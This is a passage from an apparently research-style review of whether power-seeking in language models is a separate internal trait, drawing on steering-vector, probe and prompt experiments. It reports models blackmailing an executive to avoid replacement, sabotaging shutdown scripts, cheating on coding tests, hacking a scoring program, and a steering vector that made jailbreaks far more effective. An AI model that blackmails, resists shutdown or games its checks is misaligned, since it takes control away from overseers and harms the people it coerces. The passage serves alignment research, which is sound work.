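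But the trait that scores highest after training isn't necessarily the one that training raised most, because it may already have scored highest before training. Figures from a related experiment on an untrained Llama model imply an average of about 3.0 out of 5 for Machiavellianism and narcissism, compared with 1.65 for psychopathy.

### One direction for misalignment or several

Berg and Lulla (2026) found in *Exploitation Without Deception* that steering along a single direction made some kinds of bad behaviour in language models more common, but not others. If all bad behaviour came from that direction, steering along it should have made every kind more common.

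In one study, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative and entitled character and once as an honest and cooperative one. The three sparse-autoencoder features selected as most characteristic of the manipulative replies were labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

The behavioural test used 12 everyday scenarios and scored the model's choices from 1 (best conduct) to 5 (worst). Amplifying all three features raised the average score from 1.38 to 2.15. The model became more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to claim credit for a team's work (both from 2 to 4), and to retaliate after a public insult (from 2 to 3.4). Scores did not change in two scenarios about deception, where the model still refused to let a colleague take the blame for something or to hide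 a car's defect from a buyer. Steering also had no effect in a separate task where the model could lie to a trusting partner for gain.

The separate task may not be able to detect deception in this model, because the answers stayed the same even when a prompt told the model to be Machiavellian. The two deception scenarios are better evidence, because the same prompt affected them while the features did not. Under that prompt, the 12 scenarios averaged 4.83, a total only 2 points below the maximum, so each deception scenario must have scored at least 3.

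Even so, the behavior that stayed unchanged may be narrower than deception as a whole. The steered model became much more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue, which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation. It also endorsed hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both involve deceiving someone by staying silent.

Amplifying one feature at a time had more specific effects. The feature for manipulation and control raised exploitation without affecting aggression or callousness. The feature for acting without consequences made the model more willing to retaliate and to ignore bullying. The feature for disregarding societal expectations mainly strengthened harmful choices that the model already endorsed. Berg and Lulla say the features work in synergy, but simple addition explains the scenario scores at least as well. The three features raised the average score by 0.19,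 0.34 and 0.32 when amplified separately, which adds up to 0.85, and by 0.77 when amplified together.

These results count against the strongest form of the shared-trait view, in which one direction controls everything. They give some support to the separate-representation view, which predicts something close to a feature for control that does not affect aggression. However, none of the tests measured whether the model takes power. The experiment also covers only one model, and its five trials per condition repeated the same items. The very large standardised effects therefore mostly reflect how little the answers varied between repetitions.

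A model can show emergent misalignment and still have separable features for individual traits. Ordinary fine-tuning may change many traits together because pushing the model along one broad direction is the easiest way to fit the training examples, even if the model also has narrower features that researchers can adjust one at a time with careful steering. Someone asking whether power-seeking is distinct would need to specify whether they mean distinct during training or under steering.

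### Power on the circle of human values

Power-seeking is harder to separate from related but respectable traits, such as ambition and concern for one's reputation, than from the clearly bad traits discussed so far.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. Two of them are kinds of power. Dominance is control over people, and resources is control over material and social resources. They are next to each other, between achievement and face, which is the security and power that come from a good public image. Care for members of one's own group is directly opposite dominance, and commitment to equality and justice for everyone is directly opposite resources.

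Schwartz's theory is therefore a mild shared-trait view. It implies that people who want power also tend to want success and to care less about others. Dominance is only one kind of power in this theory, so a model that hoards money and a model that gives people orders would both be seeking power, but only the second would be seeking dominance.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether steering vectors for these values have the same arrangement. They compiled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. They used 200 examples per value to compute a steering vector, and then compared the vectors with the theory as follows:

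1. Subtract the average of all 20 vectors from each one, which removes whatever they have in common, and scale the results to length 1.
2. Take the dot product of every pair. This gives a similarity matrix with 20 rows and 20 columns, containing 190 different pairs of values.
3. Build the matrix that the theory predicts, in which each entry is the cosine of the angle between two values on the circle. Dominance and resources are 18 degrees apart, so their entry is 0.95. Dominance and caring are 180 degrees apart, so theirs is −1.
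4. Rank the 190 pairs by similarity in both matrices and compute the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order matches perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers computed the vectors. The table shows four of their seven methods, along with the unsteered activations, for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning. The last column shows how much more often the model chose the answer expressing the target value when steered, measured before instruction tuning.

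| Source of the vectors | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning | Gain from steering (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Optimisation on preferred answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Optimisation on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Unsteered activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | none |

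The upper two methods compare the model's activations on contrasting answers. The optimisation methods search for any vector that makes the model give the desired answer. They steered this model almost as well, but their vectors had little or none of the predicted structure. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that such vectors are shortcuts that change the output without matching how the model represents the value. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the optimisation methods steered less well than the upper two, gaining about 6 points compared with about 18 and 20.

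A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. Its square is about 0.26, so the theory accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The reported p-value is below one in ten trillion, but it probably overstates the certainty a good deal, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent even though they all come from the same 20 vectors.

The data may also have created some of the structure. Most examples come from arguments about public issues, and one argument can express several values. If many arguments express both dominance and achievement, the vectors for those values will look alike whether or not the model treats them as related. When Abootorabi and colleagues preferred arguments with a single value, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for unsteered activations fell by a similar proportion, so the different mix of examples may explain part of the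 drop. All these correlations describe the circle as a whole, and only 37 of the 190 pairs of values involve either kind of power, so power could fit the theory much better or worse than average.

The cross-value transfer test is closer to behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value and measured how often it then chose answers expressing each of the others. Because some steering vectors are strong and some values are easy to promote, they subtracted each vector's average effect and each target value's average gain. According to the theory, the remainder should be positive for neighbouring values on the circle and negative for opposite ones.

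For methods that compare activations, transfer mostly followed this pattern. On Qwen, the rank correlation between transfer and closeness on the circle was 0.33 to 0.83 for these methods, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimisation methods. If the pattern holds for power, a dominance vector made by comparing activations would also make a model's outputs favour achievement and show less concern for others. Someone who saw both effects could easily mistake a normal relationship between values for a bad persona.

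Answering multiple-choice questions about public issues is very different from taking control of a server, but the result gives researchers a useful baseline. The theory predicts some overlap for any value, so a power vector that changes a few other traits is not enough to support the shared-trait view. The overlap with cruelty would need to be larger than expected from power's position on the circle. The circle is a less reliable guide to the expected overlap in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones most people use.

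### Power with and without a prompt

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used a simpler version of Schwartz's theory, in which power is one of ten values and covers both social status and control over people and resources. They computed two vectors for each value. For the prompted vector, they told the model to prioritise the value. For the intrinsic vector, they collected answers to ordinary user questions without this instruction and sorted them by whether they expressed the value. Each vector is the difference of averages between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not.

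This comparison tests the earlier suspicion that a prompt to play a power-seeker also adds obedience. Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted one to isolate what the prompt added. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, even though they came from values as different as tradition and pleasure.

The average of these differences affected compliance in general. Han and colleagues added it, along with prompts encouraging compliance, to models given harmful requests. On one standard set of requests, the success rate of these attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. A power-seeking vector made by prompting may therefore contain a large component that makes a model do what it is told. This would also make power-seeking look more closely related to misalignment, since an obedient model will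 follow harmful instructions too.

The intrinsic vectors have less of this problem, and they make power look more separate from selfishness. Han and colleagues compared their vectors in Qwen2.5-7B with persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The intrinsic vector's similarity was 0.03 with altruism and −0.21 with forgiveness. The power and altruism directions are therefore almost at right angles, whereas their similarity would be strongly negative if wanting power were just the reverse of caring about people. The prompted vector's similarity was 0.23 with altruism and 0.09 with forgiveness, perhaps because all prompts that assign a character have something in common.

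Han and colleagues also steered the same model in MACHIAVELLI games. They used fixed vectors for power and for benevolence (the value of looking after the people one is close to), unlike the earlier experiment with these games. The table shows the change relative to the unsteered model.

| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, prompted | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Power, intrinsic | +6.6% | +9.0% |
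| Benevolence, prompted | −3.1% | −7.5% |
| Benevolence, intrinsic | −3.2% | −9.8% |

Steering towards power increased violations slightly more than it increased power-seeking, which seems to be evidence against a separate representation of power-seeking. This result is partly because the games' plots link power with violence, so even a model that sought only power would commit more violations.

Comparing the vectors is more helpful, because if a single trait controlled both scores, every vector should change them in about the same ratio, at least for small changes. The change in power-seeking was 0.92 times the change in violations with the prompted power vector, but only 0.41 times with the prompted benevolence vector. For the intrinsic vectors, the ratios were 0.73 for power and 0.33 for benevolence. This suggests that at least two things inside the model affect the scores, and that the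 power vectors contain more of whatever drives power-seeking than the benevolence vectors do.

The ratios also imply that, if the effects of the prompted vectors simply add, combining one unit of the power vector with 1.64 units of the benevolence vector would leave violations unchanged (12.3 − 1.64 × 7.5 = 0). Power-seeking would still rise by about 6.2% (11.3 − 1.64 × 3.1). For the intrinsic vectors, the corresponding rise would be about 3.7%.

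If the shared-trait view is right, the combined vector should have almost no effect on power-seeking. The calculation needs experimental support, because the effects of large vectors often do not add and Han and colleagues give no error bars for these scores. The benevolence vectors changed power-seeking by only about 3%, so a small error in that figure would change the ratios a lot.

### Distinct to what degree

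Comparing the directions for two traits gives one way to measure how distinct the traits are. If the directions for power-seeking and immorality have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, the part of the power-seeking direction that does not overlap with immorality has length √(1 − c²). This length is 0.8 for a similarity of 0.6, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. For a similarity of 0.95, it is about 0.31, and a researcher would have to steer roughly three times as hard along the remainder to move the same distance away from immorality.

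Geometry alone is not enough to show whether two vectors affect behaviour differently, because the length of what remains after removing their overlap may not match the size of its effect. Han and colleagues removed from each intrinsic vector the part that overlapped with the matching prompted vector. Steering with the remainder raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 1.74 for the whole vector. When they instead removed the overlap from the prompted vectors, the effect fell much less, from 2.21 points to 1.62. Researchers could apply the same procedure to power-seeking and immorality, and report how much of the effect on power-seeking remains after removing the overlap.

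So far, power-seeking seems partly distinct from immorality, judging by the ratios in the games and its near-zero similarity with altruism. But emergent misalignment suggests that ordinary training may still change the traits together. The case for separating power-seeking from dominance or ambition is weaker, mainly because hardly anyone has tested it. The vectors that Han and colleagues use for power combine status, dominance and resources from the start.

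### The comparisons a convincing study would need

In the study of office politics, one model was trained on power-seeking without open malice. A stronger version would use four copies of the same model, trained on examples matched for length, tone and setting.

| Training examples | If the traits are separate | If they are one shared trait |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks control, treats people well | Power-seeking rises, cruelty barely changes | Both rise |
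| Cruel, has no interest in control | Cruelty rises, power-seeking barely changes | Both rise |
| Seeks control and is cruel | Both rise | Both rise |
| Neither | Little change in either | Little change in either |

The second row matters as much as the first because, if training on power-seeking leaves cruelty unchanged, this may only mean that the model's cruelty is harder to change. Seeing each trait change without the other would rule out that explanation. The fourth copy shows how much of any change comes from fine-tuning itself.

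Steering experiments need a similar baseline. In Berg and Lulla's study, the unsteered model endorsed harm 20% of the time in moral dilemmas where causing harm would achieve little. Amplifying the three antisocial features raised this to 48%, but steering them in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, also raised it, to 40%. Much of the increase may therefore be a general effect of steering. A study of power-seeking should include random vectors of the same length and vectors for unrelated traits such as humour, and should count only the effect beyond what these produce.

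To separate power-seeking from obedience, researchers could extract the direction from choices a model makes without being told to seek power. If they have to use prompts, they could give the same kind of instruction for many unrelated traits, find what the resulting vectors have in common, and remove it from the power-seeking vector.

Half the test scenarios should offer power through kind or neutral actions, such as agreeing to chair a committee, and half should offer chances to be cruel without gaining power. Scoring the model by which action it takes would avoid comparing points on two rubrics. If a judge model is needed, it should score each trait without access to its score for the other, and people should check a sample of its scores.

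To separate power-seeking from dominance, researchers could extract a direction only from examples of control over people, then test whether it changes the model's choices about money, computing resources and access to files. If it changes those choices more than a direction for achievement does, the model probably has a general representation of power-seeking. If it changes only choices about people, the direction represents dominance.

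## What actually changes power-seeking choices

Even if researchers found a direction for power-seeking that was separate from cruelty and dominance, it might not be what makes a model take power. The largest changes in power-seeking behaviour so far have come from other interventions, such as steering a model towards calm or adding a few sentences to its prompt. The power vectors that Han and colleagues tested raised power-seeking in games by 7% to 11%. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that goals and pressure matter a great deal. Pressure might still work by strengthening a representation of power.

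### Why reading is not causing

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that steering with their most accurate direction for utility, which came from logistic regression, hardly changed a model's output. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations, a and b, are both higher when a situation is good, a by 1 on average and b by 4. But a varies much less from one text to the next, with a variance of 0.01 compared with 4 for b.

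The difference of averages is (1, 4), which points mostly along b. Logistic regression is fitted to separate the two groups as reliably as possible. If a and b vary independently within each group and follow bell curves, the direction it gives is close to the difference in a and the difference in b, each divided by that variable's variance within the groups. The result is (100, 1), which points almost exactly along a.

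Suppose the later layers use only b to choose the next word. Steering by one unit along the difference of averages moves b by 0.97, while steering by one unit along the logistic-regression direction moves it by 0.01. The logistic-regression direction is therefore nearly useless for steering, even though it is the better probe. A probe for power-seeking could have the same fault if it detects a trace of the model's decision that the later layers don't use.

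Steering can also fail when the direction does affect the model's behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examines contrastive activation addition, the usual method of steering with a difference of averages. It cites earlier work in which the vector pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. In its own experiments, the vector had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. It attributes these failures to later layers being extremely sensitive to a few directions, whose effects vary erratically between inputs. Steering with only the part of the vector along these directions reversed the intended effect in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

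An average can hide such reversals. If a power vector makes a model 30 points more likely to take power in 55 scenarios and 30 points less likely in another 45, the average rises by only 3 points. Researchers should look at individual scenarios and try several layers before concluding that a vector has no effect.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Experiments on power-seeking often rely on a proxy. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper about research on AI scheming, the usual proxy is a tendency to escape human control or to beat people by illegitimate means. The paper's examples include agents that altered the board while playing a strong chess program, and models that overwrote a command to shut down.

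Blackmail to avoid replacement is a similar proxy. A model that blackmails someone gains control over that person and keeps its position. But blackmail also involves a threat and a willingness to hurt someone, so an intervention could change the blackmail rate without affecting any interest in power.

An independent researcher studied this behaviour in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model plays an AI assistant and discovers that it faces replacement and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time, it blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs and sent only honest emails in the rest. The study is carefully controlled, but it is an unreviewed online post. It covers one model in one scenario, with 15 to 20 runs per condition.

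The researcher trained probes on 83 runs that contained blackmail and a matched set that did not. At the end of the model's written reasoning, just before it acted, a probe could distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5. No probe worked reliably at the point where the reasoning first mentioned the affair as leverage.

The direction that predicted blackmail had little effect on whether the model chose it. Steering against the direction at three layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could easily be noise in samples this small. Ablating it from all 48 layers brought the rate to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. Ablating random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts.

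The experiment's design may explain why steering did so little. All the runs had the same prompt, so the model's activations were identical until it sampled its first word, and all later differences came from the words it sampled. By the end of the reasoning, those words may have stated the plan, and the probe may have detected that statement. Steering along one direction doesn't remove those words, so the model can still use them when it writes the email.

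The same design could not have found a standing tendency to seek power. Suppose the model blackmails in 67% of runs instead of 5% because it has some internal level of ambition. That level would be the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other would remove it. The failed direction is therefore good evidence that a direction can reveal a decision without controlling it, but weak evidence about whether the model represents a tendency to seek power.

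The researcher had more success with a direction for emotion, derived from 20 pairs of sentences. Each pair described the same situation, once in a desperate tone and once in a calm one.

| Steering at layer 16 | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
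| Towards desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The middle three blackmail rates match 2, 10 and 12 runs out of 15. If those are the counts, the fall from 10 to 2 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.008 on Fisher's exact test), but the rise from 10 to 12 could easily be. The random directions show that calm steering did more than disrupt the model generally. At strength 2, random directions left no coherent output, while calm steering removed the blackmail and left most runs coherent. The researcher did not test random directions at strength 1, where the result for calm is clearest.

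The desperation direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the decision direction that had failed, which leaves a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66. If steering along the decision direction does nothing, and effects simply add, this perpendicular component must be what changes blackmail. It may be the emotional part of the desperation direction, but the researcher gives that interpretation only about even odds. The researcher also steered along the two directions at different layers and on different scales, which could also explain the difference in results.

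### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes the emotional interpretation look more plausible, because it reports a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back through the model and extracted a vector for each emotion.

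These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much of a painkiller they had taken and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell, although only a number in the prompt had changed.

In the blackmail test, the model played an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read emails in which an executive begged a colleague to keep his affair quiet. It became active again when the model reasoned about its own situation, and peaked as the model noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. Activation returned to normal once the model went back to ordinary emails.

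The researchers then steered the model to test whether the correlation was causal. Without steering, it chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The experiment used an early, unreleased version of the model, and Anthropic reports that the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This is only suggestive evidence that anger didn't work by strengthening a drive for power. If it had, we would expect the angrier model to protect its leverage, but strong steering might also have damaged the model's planning.

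Steering with the same vectors also affected cheating on programming tasks with requirements the model could not meet, with "desperate" increasing it and "calm" reducing it. Passing a test by a trick gives the model hardly any power, so desperation seems to affect how far the model will go to avoid failure in general. Such a direction would fail the test of separateness, even though steering along it changes whether the model blackmails people.

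These results fit parts of both the shared-trait view and the planning view, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor whose idea of a character's feelings affects the performance, which is close to the shared-trait view. But the character here is someone under pressure, who does not have to be ruthless. The emotion vectors also mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the current or next piece of text, while the shared-trait view usually describes a lasting trait. On the planning view, desperation might change how the model weighs finishing a task against harming someone.

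### Vectors with no obvious link to power

Steering can change how often a model blackmails even when the vector doesn't represent a named emotion. *Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models* describes a vector derived from Gemma-3-27B's responses to Zen koans, the paradoxical stories and questions of Zen Buddhism. Steering with it cut blackmail by 46 percentage points in a scenario where the model faced shutdown and replacement. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 2.4 points, so the model had not simply stopped working.

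The study also found directions that influence what the model says about its own survival. Ablating the refusal direction raised the share of responses affirming self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing the direction for the Assistant's identity had a similar effect through an orthogonal mechanism. The self-preservation representation behind both effects was separate from the koan direction, so the fall in blackmail did not come through self-preservation or refusal.

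This is the clearest evidence here that a model can have a representation close to power-seeking and that an intervention can greatly reduce the behaviour without using that representation. But it comes from one model and one blackmail scenario, and a model's statements about wanting to survive may have different causes from its acts of self-preservation. The koan vector might also work by making the model calmer, which would fit the studies of emotion, but that is a guess.

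How a model expects to be graded also matters. Researchers built a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that a script would check its answer, and in the other, that a person would evaluate it. In the MACHIAVELLI games, steering towards the script increased power-seeking, killing and physical harm. Deception and manipulation became less common, which may again reflect the games' plots. The work is an early, unreviewed report on a single model.

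In one scene, a vampire charges at the player with a sword. The model shot the vampire when steered towards the script, reasoning that this was usually the safest choice in a text adventure. It used supernatural charm when steered towards the person. The model could have shot the vampire because it was treating the scene as a game to win, which would be a change of goal. The researchers suspect a change of persona, because the vector also made the model less agreeable and more Machiavellian in ordinary conversation.

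The two kinds of prompt differ in what the grader rewards as well as in who grades. A script checks whether the answer is correct, while a person rates its overall quality. Another researcher separated these factors with four conditions: a machine checking correctness (MC), a machine rating quality (MQ), a human checking correctness (HC) and a human rating quality (HQ). Treating each label as the average activation in that condition gives two directions:

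- grader = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]
- criterion = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

The grader and criterion directions add up to MC − HQ, the original contrast. The researcher removed from each direction the part that overlapped with the other, then steered the model with what was left. On questions about wanting more power, a judge model gave the unsteered model 19 out of 100. The original vector raised the score to 33, the grader direction raised it to 42, and the criterion direction lowered it to 13. A random vector of the same length as the original gave 24. The rise therefore seems to come from the machine grader rather than the emphasis on correctness.

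These scores describe how the model talks about power, have no error bars, and come from a follow-up that its writer called rushed.

The original vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.018 with a direction for ruthless versus ethical behaviour, so a vector can raise power-seeking scores without pointing towards ruthlessness. The original vector's similarity with a general contrast between machines and people, with no mention of grading, was 0.535, so some of the effect may come from a machine-like character. The original researchers also built a vector from prompts with a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering away from the human grader with that vector did not produce the same rise in power-seeking, so removing the human grader is not enough by itself.

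### Transfer between questionnaires about AI risk

If one trait underlies several risky behaviours, a vector that changes a model's answers on one questionnaire should also change its answers on others. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand tested this on the open model Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's questionnaires about the risks of advanced AI.

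Their method does not require examples of a trait. For a given prompt, a small change δ to the activations at an early layer changes those at a later layer by about Jδ, where J is a matrix called the Jacobian. The method looks for vectors v of length 1 that make Jv as long as possible. If J multiplies changes along one direction by 3 and along another by 0.5, the method picks the first. These vectors, and those from a similar nonlinear method, transferred between questionnaires better than vectors from contrastive activation addition.

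In a related experiment with the same model, the researcher found vectors using a single question about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) and tested them on 60 questions about corrigibility and 60 about survival instinct. The effects roughly carried over from one questionnaire to the other, but every method worked better on corrigibility.

Some transfer between these two questionnaires is unsurprising, since both concern whether the model accepts shutdown. Neither covers acquiring money or influence, so the result does not show transfer to power-seeking more broadly. The researcher also chose the best of 12 vectors using the test questions, which probably makes the effects look larger than they are.

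These methods select directions for their effect on later layers, not their meaning, so a vector can control answers about shutdown without representing self-preservation. Similarly, a probe can read a decision from a direction that has no effect on it. The results are also in some tension with *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, where the most sensitive directions were the least reliable for steering. Choosing vectors after seeing their effects may explain part of the difference.

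### Instructions that encourage or forbid power-seeking

Changing a prompt can have a larger effect than adding any of these vectors. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used InstrumentalEval, which has 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as evading shutdown, gaining extra permissions and self-replication. Each prompt ended with one of two short suffixes. The pro-instrumental suffix told the model to prioritise finishing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The anti-instrumental suffix told it to be transparent and comply with overrides, and forbade deception, resisting shutdown, replication and the use of credentials.

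A judge model, GPT-5.2, labelled a response as "convergence" if it proposed or endorsed one of the strategies in question. The convergence gap is the convergence rate with the pro-instrumental suffix minus the rate with the anti-instrumental suffix. The models had about 4 billion or about 30 billion parameters. Base models are only pretrained, Instruct models are trained to follow instructions, and Thinking models are trained to reason at greater length.

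| Model | Convergence, pro suffix | Convergence, anti suffix | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The percentages for 30B Instruct match counts out of 71, which would mean convergence fell from 58 responses to 2. Safety refusals rose only from 9 to 14, so most of the fall came from responses that still attempted the task. The evidence about model size is much weaker. Under the anti-instrumental suffix, 30B Instruct did better than 4B Instruct by one response, and Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few percentage points.

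Instruction-following can explain most of the gap between the two suffixes. The anti-instrumental suffix forbids much of what the judge looks for, and the pro-instrumental suffix nearly asks for it. Base models, which follow instructions less reliably, had the smallest gaps. The study gives no results without a suffix, so we cannot tell how often the models would have proposed these strategies without one, or which suffix changed their behavior more.

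A large gap is therefore compatible with all three views. A model with a strong internal drive for power might still obey a clear order to give it up. Hoscilowicz makes no claim about what happens inside the models. The study is small and uses an automatic judge to score one written response per scenario. A model that endorses copying itself in text might behave differently when it has to run the command.

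### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and let them run commands to solve them. Partway through, it warned the models that a script would shut them down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that several models changed or disabled the script to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the prompt also told the models to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

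*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reported later experiments on thirteen models, with more than 100,000 trials. Several models resisted shutdown, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. How often they resisted depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. Unexpectedly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which developers normally use for their most important instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

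Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in one of Palisade's environments because it misinterpreted which instruction had priority. The company's interpretability team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown had priority over the task.

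That explanation seems right for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fits other models less well. Palisade tried a prompt saying that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter prompts mostly reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and in Grok 4 it rose from 93% to 97%. That rise may be noise, but resistance should have fallen sharply if confusion about priorities were the cause. Palisade's researchers concluded that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be the whole explanation.

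Even the result for Gemini has another interpretation. The model might represent staying switched on as useful for many goals, but a direct order might influence its choice more. A clearer prompt would then remove the resistance because it contains a stronger order, whether or not the earlier prompt had confused the model.

Critics of the self-preservation reading distinguish narrow from general instrumental reasoning. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop its assigned task. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The narrow kind is enough to explain Gemini's behaviour and is what the planning view predicts. One of the researchers who ran the shutdown experiments agrees that the behaviour comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from an overall wish to survive.

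A better test would remove the reason to resist shutdown without adding an order. The prompt could say that another copy of the model will finish the remaining problems, or the shutdown could come after the last problem. If a model interferes with the shutdown script only to finish the problems, it should then stop interfering.

For the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the program into accepting cheats.

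### Whether pressure acts through a representation of power

Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with a separate representation of power-seeking. Desperation might lead to blackmail by strengthening that representation, just as hunger leads to shopping by strengthening a desire for food. Steering towards calm would then reduce blackmail by weakening the representation. Similarly, on the shared-trait view, desperation might strengthen a persona and calm might weaken it.

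Finding that pressure is an earlier cause does not rule out the proposed representation as a cause, because both could belong to the same causal chain. To test this, researchers would have to vary the pressure while holding the representation fixed. None of the studies above did this.

Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that supposedly represents power-seeking, and m is its average reading when the model is under little pressure. The experimenter replaces the activations h with

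h′ = h + (m − v·h)v

which fixes the reading at m. Unlike ablation, which sets the reading to 0, this keeps it at a value the model normally produces, so it should be less likely to cause gibberish. The experimenter then measures how often the model chooses blackmail under low and high pressure, with and without this change. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Low pressure | High pressure |
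|---|---|---|
| Reading free to change | 15% | 75% |
| Reading fixed, if pressure acts through v | 15% | 20% |
| Reading fixed, if pressure bypasses v | 15% | 75% |

Pressure raises the blackmail rate by 60 points when the reading along v is free to vary. If holding the reading fixed reduces this increase to 5 points, about 92% of the effect (1 − 5/60) depended on v. If the increase stays at 60 points, either v played no part in it or the model holds the same information in other directions that the experimenter did not fix.

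If v overlaps with desperation, fixing the reading along v would cancel part of any push towards desperation, and blackmail might fall simply because the model is less desperate. To guard against this, the experimenter can create pressure by changing the scenario, such as the time left before replacement, and check that the desperation reading still rises as before. As a control, the experimenter should also fix the reading along an otherwise unrelated direction that overlaps with desperation to the same degree.

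The impossible programming tasks would be a useful comparison, because desperation increases cheating on them just as it increases blackmail in the blackmail scenarios. If v represents power-seeking specifically, holding it constant should stop pressure from increasing blackmail but leave the effect of pressure on cheating almost unchanged. If v represents a ruthless persona, holding it constant should reduce both effects. On the planning view, no direction for power should block the effect on blackmail in every scenario, and the model under pressure should still choose blackmail wherever it predicts that blackmail will work.

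## How each view changes the check that power-seeking has been removed

The right way to check that training has removed power-seeking depends on which of the three views is correct. A check suited to one view can miss power-seeking of the kind another view describes.

### If power-seeking has its own representation

On the separate-representation view, the work begins before the training, while the model still seeks power and can supply examples of it.

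1. Find a direction v from choices the model makes without being told to seek power, and confirm that v passes the five tests. Record v·h just before the model takes power and just before it does something else.
2. Train the model without using v. Training that penalised a high reading could teach the model to make the same choices with a low one.
3. Measure v·h in the trained model on new scenarios, including unfamiliar settings and kinds of power.
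4. Search the trained model again from scratch, in case another direction now does the same job.
5. Add v back and see whether power-seeking returns.

The fourth step is difficult because a well-trained model gives few power-seeking replies to analyze. The persona-vector method had this problem with a model that mostly refused to act evil. The developer can instead run the trained model on replies written by the original model and compare its activations on the power-seeking replies with those on the others. However, the trained model is then reading the original model's choices, so this search may find only the trained model's concept of power.

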